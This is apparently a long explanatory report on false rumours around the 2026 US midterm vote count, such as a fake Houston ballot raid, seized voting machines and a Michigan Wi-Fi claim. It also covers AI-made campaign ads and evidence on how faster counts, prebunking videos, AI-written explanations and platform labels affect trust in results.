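At 7:45 a.m. Eastern time on Election Day, fifteen minutes before polls opened in Houston, an X account in the name of Jonathan Gregory claimed that the FBI had raided a warehouse there the night before and found more than 20,000 fraudulent ballots, all marked for Democrats. The post had a byline and a dateline, like a news report, and included three pictures.

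The FBI said the same day that "no election-related operation occurred", according to Lead Stories' *FBI Did NOT Find More Than 20,000 Fraudulent Ballots in Houston* (2026). Gregory's Facebook page lists its owner as a comedian and gives a birth date of 1 April, but not all accounts under that name carry a comedy label. If the post was a joke, readers on X could easily have missed it. The text has no punchline and ends by calling on law enforcement to pursue every lead.

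Users shared the post nearly 10,000 times, according to an American television report that CCTV's *美中期选举传言频现 多条被证伪* (2026) relayed three days after the vote. CCTV, China's state broadcaster, has an interest in making American elections look chaotic, but here it was passing on an American journalist's check of the pictures. The FBI vehicle in them bore the name of the bureau's Atlanta office, and the ballots came from San Francisco's elections department. A forger using an image generator would probably have asked for scenes from Houston, so the pictures seem to be recycled, and there is no published evidence that AI made them.

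The second story came from the same Facebook page. On Saturday 7 November, four days after polls closed, an X account called Paul White Gold Eagle copied a post by Gregory claiming that the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security were seizing vote-counting machines in Texas and Arizona, "with Nevada to follow". Lead Stories' *FBI, DHS Did NOT Seize Voting Machines In Texas And Arizona* (2026) used a reverse image search to match the post's photograph to one that AP had taken on 28 January, during the real search in Fulton County.

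The post also claimed that the machines held voters' names and addresses, which would let immigration agents find non-citizens who had registered. Vote-counting machines read ballots and don't hold the voter roll, so agents could not have got this information from them. Prochaska and colleagues had expected rumours in 2026 about immigration agents intimidating people at polling places. This post instead presented the agents' arrival as good news for its intended readers, Trump supporters. The Democrats had by then won the midterms, and the post offered the losing side supposed proof of fraud and the prospect of punishment.

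That would fit the idea that losing creates demand for such stories, but Gregory's page had published the Houston story before anyone had lost. Both stories combined a federal raid, a Democratic plot and an old picture. The election result may have helped the second story spread, but it can't be why the page started publishing such stories.

### A Wi-Fi signal and a dead voter

Patrick Colbeck, who works for the pillow manufacturer and election denier Mike Lindell, posted that a Michigan poll worker had detected a Wi-Fi signal from what appeared to be a foreign device inside a tabulator. He gave no picture or name. He wanted officials to inspect the machines and read their event logs, which would be reasonable if there were any evidence for the claim.

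Lead Stories' *NO Evidence There Was A Signal Connected To A Foreign Wi-Fi Device* (2026) describes a telephone interview in which Colbeck refused to identify the worker or the officials he had told. He said there was evidence of hidden connections during early voting, but that he wasn't alleging "any malfeasance". His post had gone further, listing ways in which remote access could make fraud possible. A spokeswoman for Michigan's Department of State called the claim "complete nonsense" and said nobody had reported such an incident to it. Her answer doesn't prove that no signal existed, but phones and routers also emit Wi-Fi signals, and Colbeck offered no evidence linking the signal he described to a tabulator.

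Lead Stories dates the post to 4 November, the day after the vote. But the post's ID number corresponds to 6:50 p.m. Eastern time on 3 November, about an hour before polls closed in most of Michigan. It was already 4 November in much of Europe by then. A collection of rumours that used the Lead Stories date would wrongly place the post in the counting period.

One post-election rumour began on 4 November, when a Texan wrote that his grandfather, who had died 16 years earlier, was still registered to vote in Harris County, which includes Houston. He attached screenshots of a text message reminding "Milton" to vote and of a 2010 obituary for Milton Jordan. According to CCTV, fact-checkers looked up the county's records and found a living voter in his forties with the same name. The reminder came from a private service, not from the state, and had gone to the wrong phone.

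The Texan drew a mistaken but understandable conclusion from two real documents. Finding the answer took someone who knew that the voter roll was open to inspection and thought to look for a namesake.

### Sorting the rumours by time and material

| Rumour | First known post | Polls | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump declares victory and calls counting a waste | By 1 November | Before closing | Invented post |
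| Democrats broke Westchester's scanners | 3 November, 7:13 a.m. | Before closing | Text about a real fault |
| FBI finds 20,000 fake ballots in Houston | 3 November, 7:45 a.m. | Before closing | Invented text, recycled pictures |
| Foreign Wi-Fi device in a Michigan tabulator | 3 November, 6:50 p.m. | Before closing | Text only |
| Dead man still registered in Harris County | 4 November | After closing | Real screenshots, misread |
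| FBI seizes machines in Texas and Arizona | 7 November, 2:12 p.m. | After closing | Invented text, recycled photograph |

Only two of these six rumours began after the polls closed, and only one of those is about counting votes. Two of the six used recycled pictures. None of the six is known to involve synthetic images, audio or video.

The classification covers pictures and sound better than text. Gregory's stories imitate news reports in stiff prose that a language model could have written, but nobody has published a test of whether one did. The answer would make little practical difference, because each story was a few paragraphs long and took no special skill to write.

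The six are also a small and uneven sample. Journalists chose them from public posts they could check, so a fake that circulated only in private messages could easily be missing. Fact-checkers picked up rumours such as the one about the Texas grandfather, but may have passed over hundreds of vaguer complaints about "late-night ballots" because they seemed too familiar to be worth an article.

### Many AI advertisements, no documented AI fake of the count

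AI was common in the campaign itself. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reported that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated advertisements by October, worth more than $137 million. The figure for the 2024 election cycle was $50,000. The project thought its 2026 total was almost certainly too low, because AI is hard to detect. The money shows how heavily campaigns relied on these advertisements, which probably cost very little to make.

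Most of the known examples attacked a candidate. One showed a Republican candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton. Another, from Bruce Blakeman's campaign for governor of New York, showed AI versions of the state's governor and New York City's mayor joking about avoiding the cost of living, with Blakeman's name in a corner of the screen. *Falsi giornali locali e slopaganda* (Capoccia, 2026) found that groups on both sides had published AI attack videos and paid for websites made to look like independent local newspapers, with names such as *Ohio Pulse*.

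The makers of other fakes hid their identities. Lead Stories checked a false television report in which the politician Troy Jackson threatened to cut staff with an axe, and detection software rated its audio 99.1 per cent likely to be AI-generated. The station confirmed that it had never made or aired the clip. A second false report, with an AI voiceover, accused Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat, of sexual assault. NewsGuard linked it to a Russian influence operation, according to Newsroom America.

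These clips appeared before the polls closed and concern candidates' conduct. The documented rumours from the days after the vote include no AI-made picture of a counting room, false concession or false projection. The technology can't have been the obstacle, because someone who can fake a local station's report about an axe can also fake that station projecting a winner, and Ahmed and Doyle had found less than two weeks earlier that most image generators would produce fake election scenes.

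Demand probably explains more of the gap. An advertisement has a sponsor who gains from it before the vote, and the spending stops when voting does. After that, people who wanted to believe in fraud could already point to broken scanners and a photograph of FBI agents at an election office. This fits Simon and Altay's argument from 2024 and is better evidence for it than that year's elections provided, because AI had since become far more common in political advertising, yet the documented rumours about the count still relied on old methods.

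The AI companies may deserve some credit. On Election Day, Newton (2026) reported in *The frontier labs launch election war rooms* that the leading developers had set up special teams for the vote, and he asked whether this "old playbook" was working. A week earlier he had published an article headlined "The AI election that wasn't". If the teams blocked requests for fake counting scenes, fact-checkers would never have seen those fakes. Only the companies' own records could show how many people tried to make them.

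Researchers have not yet published measurements of AI's role in the count. Bode and Groome wrote about AI and the midterms on 19 November, but they were reporting on a meeting held days before the vote. Survey data presented there showed that election officials worried most about inaccurate AI-generated material and its possible effect on public trust. Lia Merivaki, a political scientist at Washington State University, described the threat as systemic. These forecasts and concerns can't show what people saw after 3 November. The University of Washington team's collection of 2022 rumours appeared in 2024, so a comparable dataset for 2026 may be a year or more away.

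### How quickly the corrections came

The Houston story was denied within hours. Lead Stories had archived a copy by 12:14 p.m. Eastern time, four and a half hours after the post appeared, and the FBI replied to its questions that day. The Michigan rumour took about a day to be rebutted. The false story that machines had been seized lasted longer. The fact-check is dated Monday 9 November, and some of its evidence was archived after 9 p.m. that evening, about 55 hours after the X post.

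The weekend may account for much of that. On Election Day newsrooms were fully staffed and looking for false stories, and Lead Stories had joined AP and five other newsrooms in a project to track misinformation about the midterms. By Saturday most races were over. If this pattern is general, fewer people will be ready to check a rumour that starts several days into the count, even though it may be easier to disprove by then.

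All of the corrections could be made before the final results. The Atlanta marking was visible on the vehicle, the photograph from Fulton County was more than nine months old, and the answer in Harris County was in the voter roll. The difficulty was finding someone to check each story and then reaching people who had already shared it.

Each correction relied on different evidence, some of it better than the rest. The FBI could speak with authority about its own operations, but a reader who thought the bureau was hiding something would learn more from the San Francisco ballots, because that evidence doesn't require trusting the FBI. Michigan's reply of "complete nonsense" was quick but gave sceptics nothing to examine. An explanation of what equipment the tabulators contain, and how anyone could check it, would have taken longer to write but been harder to dismiss.

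There is less evidence of how the platforms responded. The post about the supposed seizure of machines was still on X two days after it appeared, when Lead Stories wrote about it. X relies largely on Community Notes, which are corrections that users write and rate. EconoTimes' *NewsGuard Says X Left 93.1% of False Midterm Claims Unflagged* (2026) reported that NewsGuard had found notes on only 13 of the posts it examined. If the 93.1% refers to posts, NewsGuard examined about 188. Those figures come from October, before the vote, and may not hold for the days after it, when more users were watching.

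### Neither the slowest counts nor the closest races

Three days after the vote, officials were still counting ballots in Senate races in Alaska and Mississippi, according to Newsroom America's *FactCheck.org Identifies Common Themes in 2026 Midterm Messaging* (2026). The long wait in Mississippi was a surprise because forecasters had rated the state as likely to stay Republican. None of the six rumours in the table concerns either state, which suggests that a slow count and a close race are not enough to produce rumours.

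Westchester had a close race and a late count, but the accusations there began with a broken scanner in the morning. People who invented the other rumours could set them wherever their audience already expected fraud. Michigan and Arizona had featured in fraud stories since 2020, and Houston is a large Democratic city in a Republican state. The story about seized machines named states on or near the Mexican border, which suited its claims about immigrants, and mentioned no candidates.

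Six rumours are too few to settle the question, and fact-checkers may pay less attention to Alaska. To test it, researchers would have to count the posts about each state and compare those numbers with the state's margin and how long its count took, as a study of the 2020 election did for delays in counting.

A real counting problem in Shasta County, a rural Republican stronghold in northern California, also received less national attention than the invented ones. It occurred on election night under an official who denies election results. CalMatters' *California tiene un punto problemático en el recuento de votos* (2026) noted that neither ballot-box stuffing nor federal agents had caused it. Voters there had reason to ask how their county was run, but a warning that Democrats were about to steal the election wouldn't have helped them do so.

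## What election officials can do: faster counts and earlier explanations

In 2020, US states that let officials process postal ballots before Election Day attracted fewer false stories about their elections than states that made them wait. Wack, Schafer and colleagues (2026) found this difference in *Legislating Uncertainty*, among 317 false stories identified from more than 4.7 million Twitter posts. Their study is the most direct evidence that a faster count reduces rumours. Most other research on what officials can do is about explanations, and it usually relies on survey answers given just after people watch a video or read an article.

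### Early processing and false stories in 2020

Wack and colleagues compared states by their laws rather than by how long each count took. A close race prolongs the count and also gives the loser a reason to allege fraud, which could distort a comparison of count times. Processing rules avoid this problem because they are set before anyone knows the margin. The researchers argue that processing restrictions create uncertainty after the vote and that false stories spread because of it, so they advise legislators to remove the restrictions.

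But states did not adopt their laws at random. In 2020, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin gave officials no time to process mail ballots before election day, Michigan gave them almost none, and all three states were closely fought. The 317 stories average only about six per state, so a few heavily targeted states could account for much of the difference.

There is good evidence that close states attract falsehoods whatever their rules for processing ballots. Alba (2020) reported in *Battleground States See the Most Voting Misinformation* that people in several of these states saw the most distortions about postal voting between 1 September and 29 October, before anyone was waiting for a result. The media-analysis company Zignal Labs, which produced the figures, found that many of the lies followed real mistakes in sending out ballots. Pratelli, Saracco and colleagues (2023) also found in *Swinging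 in the States* that swing states mostly drew more of the Twitter debate before the 2020 vote, and more of its misinformation.

MIT's *Final Reports* list early ballot processing among the changes that Georgia, a close state, made for 2020, and officials there later carried out a statewide hand audit and a machine recount. The state still became a main target of fraud claims. One of its ballot counters, Ruby Freeman, received threats, according to Just Security's *Multiple Threats Converge to Heighten Disinformation Risks to This Year's US Elections*. One state can't disprove an average, but Georgia shows that early processing is not enough to prevent fraud claims when a candidate is determined to dispute the result.

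A stronger test would compare closely contested states and account for the stories each had attracted before Election Day. If rumours rose more after the polls closed in states that restrict early processing of postal ballots, the law would be a more convincing explanation. Politics could still affect both the law and the rumours, because a legislature that distrusts postal voting may refuse to let officials start early and also spread suspicion about the ballots.

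Even if Wack and colleagues are right, a faster count can prevent only those rumours that depend on the count. Four of the six rumours documented around the 2026 midterms began before the polls closed, including the one about Westchester's scanners.

### What a head start buys

Suppose an office receives 140,000 postal ballots before Election Day, a Tuesday. Voters drop off another 60,000 on the day, and these reach the counting hall when polls close at 8 p.m. Staff work round the clock and can check, open and scan 4,000 ballots an hour. If they can't start until 7 a.m. on Election Day, the 200,000 ballots take 50 hours and they finish at 9 a.m. on Thursday. If they process the early ballots beforehand, they can publish those votes on Tuesday evening and finish the other 60,000 at 11 a.m. on Wednesday.

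The early ballots need 35 hours of work, or four ten-hour days. Wisconsin might have needed less time. David Canon, a political scientist quoted in University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Ballot clerks asked for help. Lawmakers didn’t act. Disinformation followed*, thought a two-day head start in 2020 would have let the state finish its postal ballots by 8 p.m. He said the head start, which clerks had asked for, "would have taken care of the problem" of claims of middle-of-the-night fraud. It would have removed the night-time deliveries and updates cited in those claims, though the people making them could have looked for something else to point to.

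The Brennan Center reported in 2022 that most states allowed staff to confirm a voter's eligibility and take the ballot out of its envelope before Election Day. Nearly half, including Florida, Ohio and Texas, also let them scan ballots in advance. Scanning early saves more time, but unlike opening envelopes, it records votes in the scanner, and a leaked total could influence people who have yet to vote.

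By 2024, Michigan clerks had the option of several extra days to process ballots. Rumours about the state faded quickly that year, but so did rumours in Pennsylvania, which had not made the same change, because Donald Trump had won. Offices that use the extra days need more money for wages and a secure place to keep opened ballots, so a small office may not use them unless someone pays for it.

### Speed that costs votes

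In the example, the last ballots to arrive cause all the remaining delay. Arizona had this problem in 2022, when many voters in Maricopa County dropped off their postal ballots on Election Day. Staff had to scan each barcode, verify the signature, remove the ballot and inspect it, keeping a record at every step. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, noted that state law also made staff wait until the polling place had closed and every voter had left. In 2023 it argued for earlier processing, earlier deadlines for returning ballots and more funding.

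Earlier processing and earlier deadlines both speed up the count, but only earlier deadlines exclude people who return their ballots late. Earlier processing can even save votes, because staff who open the post a week before the election find missing signatures while voters still have time to fix them.

Those corrections matter because officials rejected over 580,000 postal ballots across the country in 2024, according to Herndon (2026), most often because of a signature discrepancy. The rejections fell unequally on racial minorities. In Washington State in 2020, officials initially rejected about 0.9 per cent of Black voters' ballots and 0.6 per cent of white voters', according to Crosscut (2023). Voters fixed most of the rejected ballots in time for officials to count them. A state that shortened the time for corrections to get a faster result would lose some of those votes, and would probably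 lose a larger share of Black voters' ballots than of white voters'.

Scott Allard, who co-led the Washington research, said that 98 to 99 per cent of ballots in any county there are signed, have a matching signature and arrive on time. Officials can therefore report nearly all ballots quickly and still leave time for corrections. Legislators who want faster results could start by speeding up the count of these problem-free ballots. In a state with four million voters, the remaining one or two per cent is 40,000 to 80,000 ballots, which matters only when the race is close.

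Accuracy also suffers if officials hurry without enough equipment or staff. Honduras tried to publish fast preliminary results in 2025, but its software misread most of the handwritten figures and its servers could not keep up. The errors probably caused more suspicion than slower, correct figures would have.

### Running totals that mislead without any wait

Counting postal ballots early also changes who leads first. Suppose candidate A wins the in-person vote by 60,000 and candidate B wins 55 per cent of 400,000 postal votes. If officials publish the postal votes first, B's supporters see a 40,000-vote lead turn into a 20,000-vote loss. Early counting makes a late change of lead less likely only when the candidate postal voters prefer wins overall.

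In *Stop the Count!* (2025), the psychologist André Vaz and colleagues tested how such changes affect people's suspicions. They ran seven studies with adults in the United States and Britain. Transparent Replications' *Report #14* describes the fourth study in detail and presents a replication with new participants.

Participants watched ten updates of what they believed was an Eastern European election count between Lukas P. and Miroslav K. The figures came from the US state of Georgia in 2020. One group saw them in roughly their true order, with the winner behind until the last update. The other group saw them in roughly reverse order, with the winner always ahead. Both groups ended on the same total. The researchers then told everyone that there were rumours of rigging, which the people running the count denied, and asked for two ratings from 1 to 10.

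| Effect of a late lead, in points on a scale of 1 to 10 | Original study (195 people) | Repeat (364 people) |
|---|---:|---:|
| How likely it is that someone manipulated the count | +1.04 | +1.14 |
| How likely it is that the wrong candidate won | +1.31 | +1.41 |

These people had no stake in the result and did not have to wait for it, yet seeing the lead change at the end made them more suspicious. Part of the trouble with a slow count therefore comes from the order in which votes appear rather than the delay. Vaz and colleagues attribute the suspicion to cumulative redundancy bias, a tendency to keep thinking well of whoever led during a contest even after the final score has made the earlier scores irrelevant.

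The two ratings measure how readily people believe a rumour of rigging that someone else has started, not whether they would start one. However, Lewis (2025) reports in *Election Tally* that in the fifth study, suspicion arose before the count had finished. The repeat of the fourth study also suggests that the effect is mostly doubt, because people who saw the late lead most often gave ratings in the middle of the scale. In the original study, people who saw it had split into a more suspicious group and a less suspicious one.

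The researchers mainly suggest announcing results only after every vote has been counted, according to Ruhr University Bochum. Their experiments don't support going that far, because the study of the Georgia figures compared two orders of publication and had no group that saw only the final result. When Bolivia's electoral authority stopped publishing for less than a day in 2019, people took the silence as a sign of fraud. In a country where thousands of local offices report separately, a ban on partial results would also encourage leaks and invented totals.

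Vaz and colleagues also recommend better forecasts and clearer explanations of why a lead may change. The Association for Psychological Science's *Unconscious Cognitive Processes May Fuel Election Fraud Beliefs* quotes Vaz on counting postal votes earlier: "It wouldn’t kill the bias, but it would change the pattern". Officials can also publish the number and type of ballots still to count next to each running total. A viewer who sees that 60,000 postal ballots remain in a Democratic city has a reason to expect a Republican's lead to shrink. Publishing these figures is sensible, but participants in the sixth study remained suspicious even when they received explanations.

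### A 40-second video from Arizona

Before Arizona's 2022 primary elections, its secretary of state made a 40-second video with the message that "accurate election results take time". This is an example of prebunking, which means giving people accurate information about an expected false claim before they hear it. Lockhart, Gaudette and colleagues tested the video on nearly 10,000 Americans in the spring of 2023 (*Voters distrust delayed election results, but a prebunking message inoculates against distrust*, 2024).

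The researchers showed the video to a random half of the participants. They then told everyone that a Democrat had won Arizona's 2022 election for governor, and also told a random half that news organisations had taken six days to call the race. Nobody heard anything about fraud. The table gives the share of each group who said they trusted election results in Arizona "some" or "a lot".

| | Not told of the delay | Told of the delay | Effect of the delay |
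|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No video | 66.7% | 60.2% | −6.5 points |
| Video | 69.1% | 64.1% | −5.0 points |
| Effect of the video | +2.4 points | +3.9 points | |

The video recovered 3.9 of the 6.5 points of trust lost when people heard about the delay, or 60 per cent. In the paper's table, people who saw the video and heard about the delay still trusted the results 2.6 points less than people who did neither. The abstract is therefore wrong to say that the video "more than makes up for" the loss of trust, and the main text is more accurate in saying that it removes most of the distrust.

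UC San Diego's press summary, *Election Officials Can Boost Voter Trust in Delayed Results with Early Communication*, gives the correct figure of 2.6 points but wrongly describes it as the fall in trust among people who watched the video. News of the delay reduced their trust by five points, from 69.1 to 64.1 per cent. The 2.6 points come from comparing people who saw the video with people who did not.

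There is only weak evidence that the video protected people against bad news, despite the word "inoculates" in the paper's title. Hearing about the delay lowered trust by 6.5 points among people who hadn't seen the video and by 5.0 points among those who had. With at most about 2,500 people in each group, the 1.5-point difference could easily be chance, and the researchers found no evidence that the video changed the effect of the delay. The video seems to have raised trust by a few points whether or not people heard about the delay, which is still useful to an election office, and it was cheap to make.

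The experiment also gives the clearest evidence that waiting does some harm by itself. A single sentence about a six-day delay, which made no accusation, led about one in ten of the people who would have trusted the results to distrust them. The effect was 9.6 points among Republicans and 3.6 among Democrats. Lockhart and colleagues think people may explain an unexpected delay with fraud stories they already know, which would affect Republicans most because their leaders have told more of those stories. But the Republican candidate also lost the race, and the experiment didn't test a slow count that a Republican won, so it can't separate the effect of familiar fraud claims from disappointment at losing.

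The video helped Republicans most too, raising their trust by 7.5 points. Most participants lived outside Arizona, so an official could reach people in other states who might be expected not to care. However, participants all answered questions about a race that had ended months earlier, and the survey measured trust, not whether they would share a rumour.

### New facts worked better than warnings

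Many prebunking messages begin with a forewarning, a notice that other people may try to mislead the reader. Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2025), in *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility*, tested whether forewarnings help. In January 2023, one group of Americans read information from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, about how officials secure elections. A second group read a forewarning before the same information, and a third read something unrelated.

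| Share who believed false claims about elections | Everyone | Republicans |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unrelated material | 19.5% | 41.3% |
| Facts with a forewarning | 12.3% | 24.4% |
| Facts alone | 10.6% | 19.7% |

Without the forewarning, the facts more than halved the share of Republicans who believed the false claims. Adding the forewarning weakened this effect, and the researchers suggest that it made Republicans sceptical because many of them regard fact-checkers as biased. Dartmouth's *Public Trust in Elections Increases With Clear Facts* nevertheless opens its summary of the research by recommending warnings along with the facts. An official who read only the first lines might therefore begin a message with the warning, which is its least useful part.

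These were large changes in what people knew, and the false claims closely matched the facts they had just read. Their general confidence hardly changed, with about 87 per cent of each group expressing confidence in the 2022 election. Confidence was already high, so it had little room to rise, but people can also know how officials test a voting machine without trusting those who run the election.

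Before the 2022 midterms, the same team had compared prebunking with statements by Republican judges and officials who had rejected Trump's claims of fraud. Among Republicans, 43.8 per cent of those who read the statements accepted that Joe Biden had rightfully won in 2020, against 38.5 per cent of those given the prebunking facts about security and 32.5 per cent of those given neither. On the question of who won, people seem to listen to speakers who contradict their own side, as Mike Lawler did in Westchester when he said there were no "shenanigans". A survey experiment can't show how well this works on a tense Election Day.

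In Brazil in February 2023, statements mostly from allies of the defeated president, Jair Bolsonaro, raised the share expressing confidence in the 2022 election from 56.6 per cent to 64.2 per cent. Facts from the electoral court raised it to 63.4 per cent and were better at reducing belief in fraud. Brian Fogarty, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "genuinely novel information" worked best, such as details of how officials protect votes at the polls and during the count. Election offices can supply many procedural details that most voters have never heard.

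### Explanations written by AI

Staff are too busy during a count to write a careful explanation of every rumour. In *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model could write these explanations. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an article that promoted a false rumour and a set of facts from CISA, and asked it to write a prebunking article. They refined their instructions on one rumour until reviewers wanted no more changes, then used the same instructions for four others.

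In August 2024, 4,293 registered voters read either one of these articles or an AI-written piece about remote work. All of them then read an article from Breitbart, a right-wing news site, that promoted the rumour. On a scale of 0 to 10, belief in the rumour rose from 4.89 to 5.32 among people who had read about remote work and fell slightly, from 4.85 to 4.78, among those who had read the prebunking article. The four articles that the model wrote without human review of the text worked as well as the reviewed one, but they were about different rumours, so the comparison is rough.

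The articles worked best against a rumour about implausibly old people on the voter roll. The Breitbart article raised belief in it by one point among unprotected readers and by only 0.05 among the others. The articles did not work against the "blue shift" rumour, that a late change in the totals proves fraud, which matters most during a count. Linegar and colleagues reply that people did not need protection from it, because the Breitbart article had persuaded no one. But unprotected readers rated that rumour at 5.21 before they read anything, above the average for all five, so many people already half-believed it and the explanation did not change their minds.

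The sample for each rumour was small, so this failure is weak evidence on its own, but it fits the sixth of Vaz and colleagues' studies, in which explanations did not dispel suspicion of a late lead. Officials explain late shifts more often than almost anything else about the count, yet the evidence for doing so is weaker than for explaining voter rolls or machine tests.

*AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial, run with 5,432 registered voters around the 2024 presidential election. This time GPT-4o delivered the material either as an article or through a chatbot that discussed the rumours and answered questions. The articles reduced belief in rumours about as much as the chatbot did, but only about an eighth of participants were in the article groups, so the trial could have missed a small difference. Articles are also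 easier for an election office to check before publication, because a chatbot can make a new mistake in any conversation, as several did in the Brennan Center's 2026 test.

In this trial, belief in rumours that the material had not mentioned also fell, by 0.48 points, slightly more than belief in the rumours it had addressed. If that holds up elsewhere, an election office would not have to anticipate every rumour.

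### How long the effects lasted

| Experiment | What people reported | Straight after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaz and colleagues, study 4 | Suspicion after a late lead | +1.04 on a 10-point scale | No follow-up |
| Lockhart and colleagues | Trust, after news of a delay | +3.9 points with the video | No follow-up |
| Carey and colleagues, before the 2022 midterms | Belief that fraud was common in 2020 | Lower after prebunking | Still lower in December |
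| Carey and colleagues, January 2023 | Belief in false claims | −7.2 or −8.9 points | No follow-up |
| Linegar and colleagues, August 2024 | Belief in a rumour, 0 to 10 | About −0.5 | Smaller, but still lower after a week |
| Linegar and colleagues, August 2024 | Confidence in the national election, 0 to 10 | +0.19 | No clear effect after a week |
| Linegar and colleagues, October–November 2024 | Belief in a rumour, 0 to 10 | −0.32 | −0.20 after one to three weeks |
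| Linegar and colleagues, October–November 2024 | Confidence in the national election, 0 to 10 | +0.16 | +0.08, which could be chance |

Specific beliefs lasted better than general confidence. A week or two is long enough to cover most counting periods if people see the material just before Election Day. In the last trial, however, researchers questioned participants again from 11 November, when participants already knew that Trump had won. None of these trials followed participants through several days of a close, unfinished count, when new rumours would reach them every few hours.

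After Trump won in 2024, Republicans' confidence relative to other voters' rose by about one point on the 10-point scale, roughly six times the immediate effect of the AI-written prebunking. Officials can correct particular falsehoods, but they can't change how winning or losing affects voters' confidence.

*Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues against an older view that partisan loyalty makes people ignore facts, and cites recent research in which people usually moved towards the evidence. The other experiments support this. Lockhart and colleagues found larger effects among Republicans, and Carey and colleagues often found larger effects among people who started out misinformed. The first trial by Linegar and colleagues found little difference between the parties and no sign that corrections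 strengthened anyone's false beliefs.

### Warnings of delay as evidence of fraud

In 2022 some commentators argued that if officials knew before the vote that the count would be slow, they must have planned to use the extra time to cheat. Michael Knowles had told his followers before Election Day to distrust a longer count. Announcing a delay may therefore give officials' opponents a story to use against them before anything has gone wrong.

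The Arizona experiment partly tests whether the video made people suspicious. People who watched it and heard nothing about a delay trusted the results 2.4 points more than those who saw no video, whereas suspicion should have lowered their trust. Trust rose most among Republicans, who should have been the quickest to suspect a plot.

But participants watched the video without hearing a hostile commentator's interpretation of it. In *Can prebunking messages convince voters to trust delayed results?*, a brief for officials, Lockhart, Gaudette and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how well the message would work against specific theories of fraud. A better test would show some viewers a post like Knowles's straight after the video.

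Experience in 2020 also suggests that accurate warnings have limited power. Before that vote, Starbird, Caulfield and colleagues told the public in *Uncertainty and Misinformation* that many winners would probably not be known on Election Day and that the lead might shift between the parties. *The 2020 Election Integrity Partnership* (2020), which looks back at the same effort to prepare journalists and voters, notes that much of what the researchers had predicted happened, including premature claims of victory and "statistical evidence" of fraud. These claims spread despite the warnings, though nobody can know whether they would have spread further without them.

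Silence would not have protected Arizona officials in 2022 either, because the count was going to take days whatever they said and an unannounced delay would have looked worse. The objection applies better to how officials word the warning. "Expect delays" leaves people to guess the reason. If officials instead announce that the county expects 290,000 ballots on Election Day, must verify every signature and will publish new totals at 7 p.m. each evening, people have something to check. The office then has to keep to its timetable, because a missed update would give people a new reason for suspicion, as missed deadlines did in Pakistan and Honduras.

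### Records that outsiders can check

Published records let people check an official's explanation instead of having to trust it, which matters most to those who distrust the official. The evidence on published records comes from actual elections, not experiments, so it is better evidence of whether records can settle a dispute than of whether they reduce the number of rumours.

Publishing each polling station's result is the most useful of these measures. If the authority posts a picture of every signed tally sheet, parties and journalists can add up the figures and compare each sheet with the copy their observers took home. Anyone who wanted to change the national total would then have to alter sheets that other people already held. Pakistan's Form 45 serves this purpose in principle, but a party that announces only a grand total, as Imran Khan's did, gives others nothing to verify. Publication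 cannot expose a false count at a polling station if everyone there signed the sheet.

Independent observers can add up the results sheets from every polling station, which avoids sampling error but takes days, or they can estimate the result that night from a random sample of stations. Suppose they sample 1,600 stations and the leader's margin typically varies by 20 percentage points from one station to another. The standard error is 20 divided by the square root of 1,600, or half a point, so the estimate should be within about one point of the true margin 95 per cent of the time. Such an estimate would expose fraud that shifted the margin by five points, but it could not settle a race as close as Honduras's in 2025, where the final margin was three-quarters of a point.

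Both kinds of check in Honduras matched the official result, but LIBRE still disputed it. In Bolivia in 2019, an independent sample on election night would have given people an estimate to compare with the Organization of American States' statement about the late trend.

*Livestreams* are harder to judge. Taiwan's open counting suggests that cameras help catch errors but also supply misleading clips. A continuous official recording is most useful when someone circulates a cut version, because staff can publish the missing minutes. In Changhua, those minutes would have shown observers correcting the worker who marked the wrong candidate. Intelligence officials warned in 2024 that foreign governments might insert AI-altered material into a stream, and an office that had kept the original recording could use it to rebut that material too.

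When a camera feed has no commentary, viewers have to work out what they are watching. Officials could add captions explaining that a worker is copying a damaged ballot or that a delivery contains postal ballots from the city's drop boxes. In Detroit, nobody inside the hall could have explained the photographer's wagon before the video spread, but staff could have put up a sign explaining the cardboard on the windows.

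### Rumour-control pages and the federal cuts of 2025

For several years CISA ran a web page called *Rumor vs. Reality*, which paired common claims about elections with short explanations of the relevant safeguards. The prebunking articles in Linegar and colleagues' first trial drew their facts from it, so the trial is indirect evidence that the page's contents can change minds, at least when a researcher shows them to people. A page that people have to find themselves probably reaches fewer of those who need it, since someone who has just seen a video of a suspicious van is unlikely to look up a federal agency's list of safeguards.

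But county officials could also link to the page at two in the morning instead of writing their own answer, journalists could quote it, and AI models could use it as a source. Linegar and colleagues say the page is no longer available and cite an archived copy from January 2025.

Early that year the Trump administration paused CISA's election-security work and ended federal funding for the Elections Infrastructure Information Sharing and Analysis Center, a network through which election offices warned one another about threats. These included cyberattacks and sometimes false claims about voting. Some officials were already afraid to be associated with the network. According to Just Security, one in Florida said they could no longer talk to constituents about working with it, or even use the word "misinformation", for fear of a backlash.

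States and counties can replace some of this. They know their own procedures better than a federal agency does, and the experiments suggest that specific, unfamiliar facts persuade people best. Arizona made its video without federal help. Counties would find it much harder to trace a video of their ballots to a Russian influence operation, as the FBI, CISA and the intelligence director's office did within days in 2024. A clerk can say that the ballots in a video are fake, but without a national network may not learn that three other counties received similar videos that morning.

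## What platforms have done after polls close

During the US presidential election of 2020, Twitter (now X) labelled about 300,000 posts as disputed or potentially misleading and made almost 500 of them hard to share. It also had a rule for the counting period that barred users from claiming a win too early. The plans that Meta and Google published for the 2026 midterms contained no such rule. By then, X and Meta relied heavily on corrections written by users, which usually appear too late to help during a count that lasts hours.

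### Twitter's rule on early victory claims

Twitter executives Gadde and Baykpour (2020) published Twitter's rules on victory claims in *Additional steps we're taking ahead of the 2020 US Election*, about a month before the vote. Users could not claim a win until state election officials had announced it or at least two national news outlets had independently projected it.

| Twitter's response | What triggered it | Effect on the post |
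|---|---|---|
| Label | A victory claim before anyone had called the race, or another misleading claim about the election | A link to reliable information, a prompt before sharing and less recommendation |
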